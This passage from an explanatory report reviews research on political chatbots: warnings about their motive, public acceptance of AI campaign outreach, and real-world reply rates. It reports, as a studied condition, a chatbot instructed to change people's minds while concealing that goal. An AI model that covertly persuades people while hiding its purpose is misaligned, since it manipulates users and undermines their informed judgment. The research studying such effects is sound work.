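| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The chatbot is biased against your party | 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade and to select information | 48% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot has instructions to change your mind and hide its goal | About 50% |

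The experiments used different models, subjects and samples, so we can't conclude from the table that a warning about purpose works better than one about party bias. "Motive" is also a loose description of what the researchers varied. The light party warning described a skew that ChatGPT had picked up from its training text, which is a bias but not really a motive. In Britain, every group already knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy. The disclosure added the chatbot's exact instructions, including the one to conceal the goal, so people may have reacted to the secrecy as much as to the purpose.

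People's assumptions about a speaker's motives can also depend on whether the speaker is a person or an AI. Stanford University (2025) reports a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages if they thought an AI had written them. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. This is an exception, since AI labels generally give no advantage. It supports the explanation based on motive, though people can be receptive to a message without being persuaded by it. The advantage should disappear once people know that the AI is working for a campaign.

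People can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. Velez and colleagues found that the openly persuasive conversation about basic income changed participants' opinions considerably, even though they rated it far higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations) and for bias (by 1.28). Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have recognized the purpose too late to resist.

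To test this explanation directly, researchers would have to describe the same chatbot as either an AI or a human expert, and as either independent or working for a campaign. If motive matters and being a machine does not, the campaign label should reduce persuasion equally whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human.

According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in their first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. The British results suggest that this disclosure will do little to reduce persuasion unless campaigns also reveal what the assistant is designed to achieve.

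### Whether people accept the conversation at all

All these experiments recruited people to talk with a chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) instead asked how people would react if a campaign contacted them. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political issue they cared about, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side.

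In the description, the researchers randomly varied whether the contact was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it shared information and answered questions or used persuasion techniques to change the person's mind. Participants gave their reactions on seven-point scales. The table shows the average effect of each change, in points.

| Reaction | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuasion instead of information, US | Persuasion instead of information, UK |
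|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding such campaigns in future | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Disapproval of the organization | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

All the effects are statistically significant except the effect of AI on willingness in both countries and the effect of persuasion on willingness in the United States. People therefore objected to AI as well as to persuasion, which qualifies the idea that only motive matters. Using AI may make little difference to whether an argument persuades people, but a good deal of difference to whether they think a campaign should use it.

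The result for willingness is puzzling because the same people said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns that used chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already too low to fall much further, but the averages were not far below the midpoint (3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain), and persuasive intent did lower willingness in Britain.

Opposite reactions may have cancelled out. In Britain, the more people avoided talking politics with those they disagreed with, the better chatbots did compared with human campaigners. Each extra point on a seven-point avoidance scale increased the effect of AI on willingness by 0.15 points. For someone two points above average in avoidance, a chatbot would raise willingness by about 0.27 points compared with a human campaigner. The American estimate was in the same direction but not quite significant. Some people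 may find it easier to disagree with a machine, even if they don't approve of it.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found no extra penalty for using a chatbot to persuade, although they had expected people to find this especially objectionable. In Britain, using a chatbot increased disapproval of the organization by about 0.63 points when the outreach was informational but only 0.33 when it was persuasive. A charity that offers neutral information could therefore lose more goodwill by using a chatbot than a campaign that people already dislike for trying to persuade them.

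Participants were reacting to a short description, and people may behave differently when they receive a message. Every campaign also opposed the participant's view on an issue they cared about a lot, so people could object less to a campaign that is on their side.

Real campaigns give a better idea of how many people take part. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that an AI texting tool messaged more than 1 million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race and had more than 10,000 conversations, or about 1%. A partner at another texting company told NPR that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5–2% of everyone contacted. These numbers come largely from companies that sell the service, but they are close to the 0.9% who wrote at least two messages after seeing Chen and colleagues' advertisement.

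If 1% of voters replied to a chatbot and it won over one in ten of them, it would gain one supporter for every 1,000 voters contacted. A warning that halved its persuasiveness would reduce this to one in 2,000, and so would halving the number of people who reply. People who disapprove of chatbots say they would ignore or block such campaigns, so disapproval could lose a campaign as many supporters as reduced persuasiveness would.
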